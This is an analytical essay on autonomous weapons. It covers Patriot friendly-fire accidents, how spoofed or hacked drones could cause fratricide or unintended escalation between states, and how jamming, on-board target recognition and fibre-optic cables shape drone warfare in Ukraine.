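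People eventually stopped the losses by restricting when Patriot could fire, not by catching a failure as it happened. The standby order issued after the Tornado shootdown did not save the F/A-18. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

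### From accidents to attacks

The Patriot shootdowns are evidence about what might happen after a deception, but not about how easily an enemy could break into a weapon, because nobody hacked the Patriots. A false track, a missing IFF reply and a crew that trusted its screen were enough to kill friendly pilots. An enemy who could create the same false picture would not need to change the weapon's software or take over its controls.

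The shootdowns also weaken the idea that requiring a human decision before each shot reliably prevents wrong attacks. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found this idea widespread in the UN treaty talks on autonomous weapons. The people who shot down the Tornado had to make such a decision. A person can prevent a wrong attack only if they have time and a source of information that the failure has not affected.

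Scharre draws the more hopeful lesson that people kept two accidents from becoming mass fratricide. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more aircraft, because the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. This is plausible, since Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But he also says that the F/A-18's loss had such a rare cause that it probably would not have happened again. Nobody knows how many lives the Air Force's order saved.

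The small number of wrong shots is also evidence that mass fratricide would not happen easily. Dozens of batteries had the same weaknesses for weeks, but those weaknesses led to a launch only when an unusual combination of events occurred. An attacker would try to produce that combination deliberately and in many places at once, so the low accident rate doesn't show that an attack would fail, but it suggests that the attacker would need more than knowledge of one flaw.

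Recent friendly fire has mostly had similar, ordinary explanations. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) lists cases from 1991 to December 2026 and attributes friendly fire in general to mistaken identification, poor communication, wrong information and errors of judgement. When the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea in December 2024, Navy investigators blamed weak joint training, poor internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15Es in one incident, and all six crew members survived. That was closer to mass fratricide than the Patriot cases were, though Central Command described it only as apparent friendly fire.

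CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft mistakenly targeted the F-16 on 4 December 2026. The military has not released its full findings. A military would have good reason to hide that an enemy had hacked its weapons, so public accident records can't rule out hacking as a factor. But Scharre's case that hacking could cause mass fratricide rests on accidents and reasoning rather than a known attack.

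### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in.

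Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a relief valve stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

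Autonomous weapons could easily have both properties, and Scharre adds that they face an enemy looking for ways to make them fail. But "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any risk above zero will eventually produce an accident. A fleet with a one in a million chance of disaster each day would have only about a 1% chance of a disaster over 27 years. The more troubling part of the theory is that nobody can reliably work out the daily risk beforehand, because the accidents come from interactions the designers did not imagine.

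Other researchers answer that some organisations, which they call high-reliability organisations, run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. The usual examples include nuclear submarines, aircraft-carrier decks and air traffic control. Such organisations defer to the people who know the equipment best, study small failures before they grow, and let whoever can solve a problem take charge. If these researchers are right, the danger depends heavily on who operates the weapon.

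Hawley accepts the ideal but says that Patriot units did not meet it in 2003 and still did not in 2017. The Army moved people to other jobs before they became truly skilled, and their training relied too much on rote drills. He had warned of these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and an Army investigator later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". This account comes from Hawley, but the other investigations also criticised the crews' training and their trust in the machine.

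Good crews would help less with a fully autonomous weapon. A skilled operator can refuse to launch it in a doubtful situation, but cannot correct it after launch if there is no communications link. High reliability would depend more on the people who design, test and update the software.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, focuses on those people. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that both theories start too late, after a military has put the system into use. American weapons software has usually followed a "waterfall" process. Officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the soldiers who will use it give their views mainly during testing at the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so soldiers may end up with confusing displays or known faults.

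The Tornado case fits this explanation well. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it. Ding also points to the Gulf War of 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. The accident was not inevitable. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but they gave the fix low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

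Ding finds the same pattern in two naval disasters. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer had argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but his company left it out. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station was steering. Sailors had found the ship's touch-screen controls so awkward that they often turned them off.

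His example of a better process is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When its flight-planning tool began to fail during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

This is good evidence that procurement contributes to accidents, but it doesn't show how much. Ding studied three accidents in depth and one success. The success was a planning tool, not a weapon, and he acknowledges that its good record comes from a single 17-day operation. He also acknowledges that the F/A-18 shootdown, with its false missile tracks, fits Perrow's theory better than the Tornado's loss does. The two theories are compatible, since a poor development process can produce the complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow warned about.

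Ding writes about accidents, but slow development also helps attackers. Some of the Pentagon test teams whose reports GAO reviewed got into weapons through flaws that earlier assessments had identified. This is the same failure to act on known problems. More frequent releases would fix such flaws sooner, but each release would also give an intruder in the update chain another chance to tamper with the software.

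### Would an army use a weapon it could not trust?

One reply is that armies don't want weapons that might kill their own soldiers. CNA notes that military leaders worry about friendly fire from autonomous weapons as well as the civilian deaths that most concern campaigners. A commander who doubted a weapon could keep it away from friendly troops or refuse to use it. If this is right, a force would never field the hypothetical fleet of 100 drones, or would field it only where it couldn't hit its own side.

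Patriot's history partly supports this reply. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. The Air Force's 2003 restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's identifications.

But between those dates the Army came to trust Patriot too much. It used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, considered the results a triumph, and made that mode routine. It then put less experienced people in charge and gave them less training. Hawley's warnings had no effect until three airmen were dead. An army's trust in a weapon seems to depend on how the weapon has performed lately, which is a reasonable guide to ordinary faults but a poor one to a flaw that an enemy has found and not yet used.

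Caution can also help the enemy. The Air Force stopped Patriot from firing after two shootdowns, when Iraq had few missiles left to take advantage. A stronger enemy who could cause two or three such incidents might provoke a similar order and then attack while the defences were holding fire. That would require far less than turning a whole fleet against its owner.

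## How could a hacked or deceived weapon start or widen a conflict?

Mass fratricide takes many weapons, but a single weapon might start a war if it killed the wrong people during a crisis. This would be unintended escalation, the start or widening of a conflict by an act that no government chose. Scharre lists it with fratricide and civilian deaths among the possible results of an accident with autonomous weapons. It could happen in at least four ways, each illustrated below with two imaginary rivals, A and B, that claim the same island.

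### An attack nobody ordered

Country A keeps armed autonomous drones over an island, programmed to attack any warship within 10 kilometres of the island. One night, false satellite signals shift a drone's calculated position by 15 kilometres. The drone treats a stretch of open sea as if it were within that distance, finds one of Country B's patrol boats there and sinks it, killing 12 sailors. A's government learns of the attack from B.

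The attacker needed much less here than for mass fratricide. One transmitter was enough, and it didn't matter which boat the drone found. But A already had to have armed drones near B's forces, with permission to attack. A government could remove most of this danger by keeping its autonomous weapons away from its rival's forces during a crisis.

People also carry out attacks that their governments did not order. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, which nearly led to American strikes on air defences in Cuba. An outsider would have found it hard to make those officers fire, but might be able to make a drone fire.

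### Malfunction, hacking or intent

B's leaders must decide whether A ordered the attack, the drone malfunctioned, or somebody interfered with it. They can't tell from the sunken boat, which looks the same in all three cases. If the drone survived, A has its software and records, but B has little reason to trust A's account of them. A may not know the cause either, because false satellite signals leave the drone's code unchanged.

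B's conclusion will depend heavily on what it expected beforehand. Suppose B puts the chance of an attack by accident or hacking at 1 in 1,000 on any given day. In calm times it puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 1 in 1,000 too, so after the boat sinks it should think there is a 50% chance that A meant it. In a crisis, B might put the daily chance of a deliberate attack at 1 in 20. The same sinking should then make it about 98% sure that A meant it (0.05 ÷ 0.051), even though the daily chance of an accident or hack is still 1 in 1,000.

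A third country that wanted A and B to fight could exploit this by waiting for a crisis and then making A's own drone attack B. All the physical evidence would point to A. UNIDIR (2023) warns more generally that malfunctions in AI systems can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

The Ukrainian drone that hit an empty Latvian fuel depot in May 2026 may have been a mild case of this, if the Ukrainian official who blamed Russian spoofing was right. Latvia did not treat the strike as a Ukrainian attack. It had almost no reason to think Ukraine wanted to attack it, and nobody had died. A and B would find it much harder to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

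When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the American government insisted that it was an accident, but Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites the case as evidence that mistakes involving automated weapons can lead to escalation. The case only partly supports that claim. Iran's leaders still refer to the shootdown decades later, but Iran did not go to war with the United States, and two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq.

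### Weapons that react to each other

Now suppose B also has autonomous drones over the island, and both sides have programmed theirs to return fire. An intruder makes one drone fire one shot. If each shot draws an average of 1.5 shots in reply, and each round of replies takes ten seconds, the tenth round will contain about 58 shots (1.5¹⁰). The two sides will have fired about 170 shots in 100 seconds, probably before anyone in either capital has heard of the first. If each shot draws an average of only 0.8 in reply, the exchange will end after about five shots.

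Fighting between two sides' drones can die down even if only one side limits its return fire. If side A's drones fire two shots for every one they receive but side B's fire only 0.4 on average, each full round is 0.8 times the size of the last. An attacker who could alter B's software might therefore do the most damage by removing that limit.

Leaders often reduce their attacks to show that they want to stop fighting. Burgess Laird writes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond to such a pause by attacking harder. According to a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article, AI systems reacting to one another could cause rapid escalation even with human oversight. This is plausible, since a supervisor who checks each shot may not notice that the exchange as a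 whole is escalating.

Scharre compares this kind of loop to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. According to a September 2010 report by two American regulators, an investment fund's program began selling $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a pace set by the amount of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which increased the amount of trading and made the fund's program sell faster. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

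The exchange objected to the emphasis on the fund, whose sales made up less than 9% of trading in the contract while its program was running. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large fake orders that had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which in finance means placing orders one intends to cancel. But he had used the same method on many other days without causing a crash. Economists who studied the trading records concluded that high-speed traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

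These investigators had records of every trade and still disagreed about the cause after years of work. Two governments in a crisis would have to work out what had happened from worse records, perhaps within an hour.

The comparison with war is weak in other ways. Nobody can halt both armies at once, as an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can reverse a missile strike, whereas the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades. But drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition, which limits how fast and how long they can fight. Opposing weapons are also usually some distance apart, while trading programs deal with each other all day. A "flash war" lasting minutes seems plausible mainly where armed machines are already within range of each other, as they are over the island.

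### Use them or lose them

In the last example, A's engineers find B's code in 50 of A's 500 drones during the crisis. They don't know what it does or how many of the other 450 contain something similar. If A waits, B may disable the whole fleet just before an invasion. Some of A's generals therefore want to attack while the drones still work.

B is under similar pressure. Once B suspects that A has found the code, it has a reason to use its access to the drones now, because it may lose that access within days. Both governments might prefer peace and still think that waiting is the more dangerous choice.

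The argument is weaker than it appears, because a general who has just found enemy code in a drone should hesitate to launch it when it might crash or attack A's own forces. Using the drones quickly makes sense only if A believes the code can disable them later but can't redirect them now. If A's ships and crewed aircraft could defend the island without the drones, A could also ground the drones and search them.

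The closest real parallel is the fear of losing nuclear weapons to an attack. Acton (2018) writes that China and Russia increasingly worry that they could not deter a non-nuclear American attack on their nuclear forces. Laird imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO might mean only to drive back an invasion, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks as these targets, and its leaders might consider using nuclear weapons while they still could. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, draw on the Cold War to argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. None of these works reports a government attacking because it had found a hacker in its weapons.

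### The officer who doubted the alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov relied on information that the warning system did not use. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had no such independent evidence.

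But Petrov's case doesn't show that people will usually get it right. He said decades later that he had thought the odds were about even, so another sensible officer might have reported an attack. Even then, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future Petrov might trust a more impressive machine too much. Designers would have to train a missile-warning model on simulated attacks because there are few real ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive the model.

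Horowitz also sees reasons for optimism: militaries want weapons that work and are reluctant to give up control of the most destructive ones, and software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and perhaps too little later, so the danger may be greatest soon after a weapon enters service. But he is writing mostly about nuclear forces, which governments handle with unusual care, and a navy might be less careful with a cheap drone. He says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. Samotin (2026), who tested 236 West Point cadets for over-reliance on automated advice, also says there is limited evidence on how militaries interact with AI.

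### What happens in wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power. All four have autonomous weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The first human deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), although she had thought that machines might destroy each other without anyone caring much.

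The players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve. If real governments did the same, they would give their weapons the most autonomy when a mistaken attack was most likely to start a war.

RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can't show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships and aircraft. The trouble in this game also came from the weapons' speed, not from hacking. Laird helped write the study, so his later essay is not independent support for it.

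Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost an unarmed Predator drone. The other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people in it. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three of the other teams did.

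Three of the seven teams chose strikes, and they were exactly the three that had lost a crew. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of that match would have been only 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for proper statistics, so he also surveyed 158 American officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. The participants were military people responding to an imaginary crisis, and elected leaders might worry more about public anger.

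The teams' discussions help explain the result. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one group agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they still worried about looking weak, and one team threatened to use force if it happened again. A series of losses might therefore lead to a different response.

These results are reassuring about cases where machines destroy only other machines, but less so about the island case, where A's drone killed 12 of B's sailors. That is more like the loss of the crewed aircraft. If B's officers reasoned like those in Lin-Greenberg's first wargame, they would probably recommend a strike. His second wargame found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation.

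*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the island example. In its wargame, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advised the American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Partway through, an AI-enabled American weapon failed to work as intended and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams then planned their response, and their choices depended partly on whether China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were. This suggests that an accident alone does not determine the outcome. But the teams played the side whose weapon had failed, so the game provides little evidence about whether China would have believed the deaths were an accident.

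Another study found that officials may become more careful when an AI system has the authority to make decisions. Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches. When the AI had that authority, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it only gave tactical help, they behaved much as they would have without it. Hesitation would help B's leaders as they consider the sunken boat, but not if the drones over the island were already exchanging fire.

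Recent public opinion research mostly measures how people feel about their own side's weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with Americans that varied how much the machine did by itself and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* extends such work beyond the United States and considers the risk of hitting the wrong target. B's government would instead need to know whether its own citizens would demand revenge for an attack that A called a malfunction.

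### Drone losses that did not lead to war

Real governments have often behaved like Lin-Greenberg's drone teams. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On 20 June 2019, when tension between the two countries was high, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the shootdown did not lead to a wider war because nobody was on board. President Trump gave the same reason, saying that a person in the drone would have made "a big, big difference". But according to The Forge, he had ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States then used cyberattacks against Iranian radars and missile batteries.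 The case supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, though the two countries came closer to a wider conflict than the outcome suggests.

In his later book, Lin-Greenberg says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, meaning that governments can clash over machines without going on to kill people. The Forge objects that the lower risk also encourages governments to take chances. Its best example began on 10 February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel then bombed the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened.

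Israel was responding to the drone's arrival, so the drone's loss did not cause most of this. Russia's intervention also shows that an outside power can stop an exchange if the fighting is slow enough for diplomats to make phone calls.

### When is a claim of malfunction believable?

If government A says its drone malfunctioned, it can express regret without admitting aggression, and government B can choose not to retaliate without looking weak.

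India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, got through a similar incident in 2022 without escalation. On 9 March an Indian missile with no warhead flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, hurting nobody. Two days later, after Pakistan had disclosed the incident, India said a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan called the explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. In August India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan might have reacted very differently if the missile had killed people.

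A government that ordered an attack can still claim it was a malfunction. The claim becomes convincing when it comes with an action that a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to take. Suppose A would apologise after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, to avoid punishment. Suppose it would withdraw all its drones and let B verify this after 90% of accidents, but after only 1% of deliberate attacks, because it would soon need them. Starting from B's earlier expectations, the chance that A meant to sink the boat changes as follows.

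| What B has seen | In calm times | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The attack alone | 50% | 98% |
| The attack and an apology | 25% | 94% |
| The attack and a verified withdrawal | 1% | 36% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why words that would convince B in a calm year may achieve little in a crisis. Even the withdrawal leaves B with considerable doubt.

Evidence B can collect itself would help more. If false satellite signals misled the drone, they probably affected other receivers in the area, perhaps including those on B's ships. B can also check whether A had moved troops or raised its readiness before the attack, and whether a second attack followed. A's explanation would be more convincing if it came before B had accused anyone. Compensation can support an apology, but it often comes too late to calm a crisis. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families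 $61.8 million in 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

A's best evidence might be the drone's code and records, but B could search them for flaws to use against A's remaining drones. A might be willing to show them to a neutral country instead. B might believe A the first time it blames a malfunction, but probably not the third, and a government that had once lied about an accident would struggle to convince anyone.

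If country A's drone attacks country B, it is riskier for A to claim that the drone was hacked than that it malfunctioned, because a hacking claim blames someone else. If A says that a third country took over the drone, B may spare A and demand action against that country. If A accuses B of hacking the drone to create an excuse for war, the accusation becomes another hostile act. A government that suspects hacking may therefore prefer to call the attack an accident until it has proof.

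## Does on-board autonomy protect against jamming and false orders?

The control link is the obvious way for a country to influence someone else's drone and use it to start a war. Some defenders of autonomous weapons therefore see independence from the link as a form of security.

### The case for cutting the link

American defence officials made this argument before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In a 2018 article for the defence news site C4ISRNET, Atherton called remotely piloted drones "an anomaly of open skies", because the United States had flown them where no enemy could shoot at them or interfere with their radio signals. Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, expected crowded frequencies and effective jamming to make remote steering difficult in future wars. Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, expected jamming systems to adapt faster than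 people could respond.

Hall wrote his 2017 article partly to support the position the United States was developing for the UN treaty talks. He lists the ability to keep operating with poor or no communications as one advantage of autonomy. The Defense Science Board also says autonomy can ease the problem of intermittent communications.

The argument for on-board autonomy is that jamming stops a weapon only if it needs the signal, and a forged order works only if the weapon accepts orders. By this reasoning, a weapon that can finish its mission alone and accepts no orders after launch is immune to both. If its owner keeps a link, the software can refuse any order that breaks limits people set before launch. The enemy must then deceive the weapon's sensors, tamper with its software in advance or shoot it down.

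Hall doesn't claim that this makes a weapon secure, and warns in the same article that attackers might take control of an autonomous weapon or reprogram it to act against its own side.

### How a drone gets through jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two ways Russia jams them. Portable jammers protect valuable objects within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, while larger equipment with powerful generators disrupts signals over much wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming also frequently interferes with its drones, according to the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces.

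A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 12 seconds to cover the last 300 metres to its target. An ordinary FPV drone that loses contact with its pilot for those 12 seconds will probably miss or crash. With automatic final guidance like the Lupynis's, the pilot can select the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. CSIS reports that target-recognition systems worked from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, so a drone can lock on well before it reaches a portable jammer.

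Some of the protection needs no trained model. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a "cruise control" mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. A pilot who sees the signal weakening can switch it on, let the drone fly through the jammed zone, and take over again on the other side.

In both cases a person still chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous. If it locks on from 1 kilometre away, its owner cannot control or recall it for about 40 seconds, whereas a weapon that searches for targets by itself might be beyond recall for hours.

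### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators said that missions with small FPV drones usually succeeded only 10% to 15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots managed 30% to 50%. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate (1 ÷ 0.12) and 1.3 at 75%.

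These are round numbers from people who use or sell the equipment. An earlier estimate was slightly different. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates had fallen to 30–50% for most FPV units and as low as 10% for new pilots, and that jamming was the main problem (The Christian Science Monitor). The official predicted a hit rate of about 80% for drones with AI. CSIS's later figure is close to that prediction, but both are informal estimates, not counts of flights.

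The improvement also reflects more than protection against jamming. CSIS gives three other reasons why drones miss: pilots make mistakes, hills and buildings block the radio signal, and moving targets are hard to hit, especially when the signal arrives two or three seconds late. Automatic guidance helps with all of these. For a pilot who already hits 50% of the time, reaching 70–80% would raise the hit rate by only about half. If the best crews received the new equipment first, some of the apparent gain would be due to their skill.

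The equipment almost certainly helps against jamming, though. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex described an attack from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

The use of AI guidance has grown quickly. Of nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had it, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones began to receive it on a large scale in 2025, followed by larger "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a drone team from late 2024 to early 2025 and was disillusioned partly because jamming affected the drones so badly. In the summer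 of 2026, Russian jamming was still disrupting Ukraine's longer-range drones and one Ukrainian service was switching most of its drones to cables, so Axe's view that AI guidance has "largely solved" the problem seems too strong.

### Jammers with a longer reach

Ukraine's medium-range drones attack fuel depots, command posts and air defences dozens of kilometres behind the front. Meduza's *Russia begins jamming Starlink to counter Ukrainian drones, Reuters reports* (2026) explains that operators control them over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In July 2026, Ukrainian commanders and pilots told Reuters that Russia was jamming these connections. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026), which draws on the same Reuters report, puts the number of jammers at ten. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says each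 can suppress Starlink over 20 square kilometres.

A month earlier, Euromaidan Press (2026) had argued that such a jammer, which costs $1.5 million, "has nothing left to break" when a drone can lock on without a live connection. This is true once the drone has locked on, but it may not get that far. A circle of 20 square kilometres has a radius of about 2.5 kilometres. If the jammer stands beside the target, the drone loses its link 2.5 kilometres away, while the systems CSIS described usually recognised targets from about 1 kilometre. For the 1.5 kilometres in between, the pilot has no picture and the drone has no target. (The newer drones may recognise targets from further away.)

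A fuel depot doesn't move, so the drone can cross the jammed area by flying to the depot's coordinates. A lorry on a road will have moved by the time the drone arrives, so the software would have to find a lorry and attack it without anyone's approval. Long-range jammers therefore give a force a reason to use fully autonomous weapons, whereas a drone whose pilot still chooses the target can beat portable jammers.

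Jamming is not yet a pressing reason for on-board autonomy. Ten jammers cover about 200 square kilometres. Axe describes the zone in which Ukraine hunts Russian supply convoys as roughly 700 miles long and 150 miles deep, or some 270,000 square kilometres, so the jammers cover less than 0.1% of it. Russia will put them where they matter most, but a powerful jammer gives away its position. In 2024, Ukrainian forces quickly found and destroyed the first one known to have worked against Starlink, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites*.

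A force can also lose a link without any jamming. Russia's army lost its access to Starlink in early 2026, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20–40% less effective as a result. The foundation expects Russia to need at least three years to find an adequate replacement. Encryption would not have helped, because the company that ran the service could still cut off access. This example supports autonomy better than many accounts of jamming do, because a weapon that works without a link doesn't depend on anyone's satellites.

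### Navigating by camera

A drone that flies without a pilot must also determine its position, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation along with the control link. One solution is visual odometry, in which the drone compares successive camera images to estimate how far and in what direction it has moved. CSIS reports that a system from the Ukrainian company ZIR flew about three miles over a test range and returned to its starting point without GPS. Engineers at Skydio, an American manufacturer, extended the ceiling of a similar method from 30 metres to 300 metres. The original limit existed because too little ground detail is visible from higher up.

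Small errors in a drone's estimate of its position add up over a long flight. An error of 1% of the distance flown puts the drone about 50 metres off after 5 kilometres and 1 kilometre off after 100. It can correct the error whenever it recognises a place from stored terrain images, like those on the Molniya and Geran drones.

Better satellite receivers can also help against jamming, without any new autonomy. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs, which fly to a point that a person chose, became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to modernised satellite navigation.

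### A cable instead of a radio

Fibre-optic control protects a drone against jamming without removing the human operator. The drone unwinds a glass fibre as it flies, which carries video back to the operator and commands to the drone. There is no radio link to jam, and an enemy can't forge commands from a distance. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes disruption of the link as negligible and the risk of interception as "virtually nonexistent". An attacker could still break into the ground station.

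Russia began using such drones in 2023, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine has since adopted them widely. They make up 70% of the drones its National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). That figure covers only one service, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) shows that the defence ministry's deliveries were also growing fast by April.

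Russia is pursuing both autonomy and fibre-optic control on one type of drone, the Molniya. The Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia in July had a trained model and no antenna to receive an operator's commands. In November, Beskrestnov reported that Russia had stepped up its use of Molniyas controlled through fibre-optic cables, with a range of up to 30 kilometres (NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026)).

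The cable has drawbacks. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped* notes that a longer cable needs a heavier reel, which leaves less weight for the warhead, and that the drone is slower and harder to fly. The cable can also break. The drones can reach 40 to 50 kilometres, which is much too short for hunting convoys 200 kilometres behind the front. Rising fibre prices have also made them less economical.

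Cable drones also need good pilots. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in *Inside Ukraine's Fiber Optic Drone War*, by the defence site TWZ, said that unskilled pilots lose a lot of equipment. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian brigade's report that the Russians opposite it still relied mostly on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators. Automatic guidance has an advantage here, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

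Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* reports figures from Oleksii Babenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, for how many fiber-optic drones reach their targets. His figure for Russian drones comes from intercepted radio conversations.

| Type of control | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, most missions | 10–15% | CSIS |
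| Radio, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS |
| Automatic final guidance | 70–80% | CSIS |
| Ukrainian cable drones, up to 15 km | 10–30% | Militarnyi |
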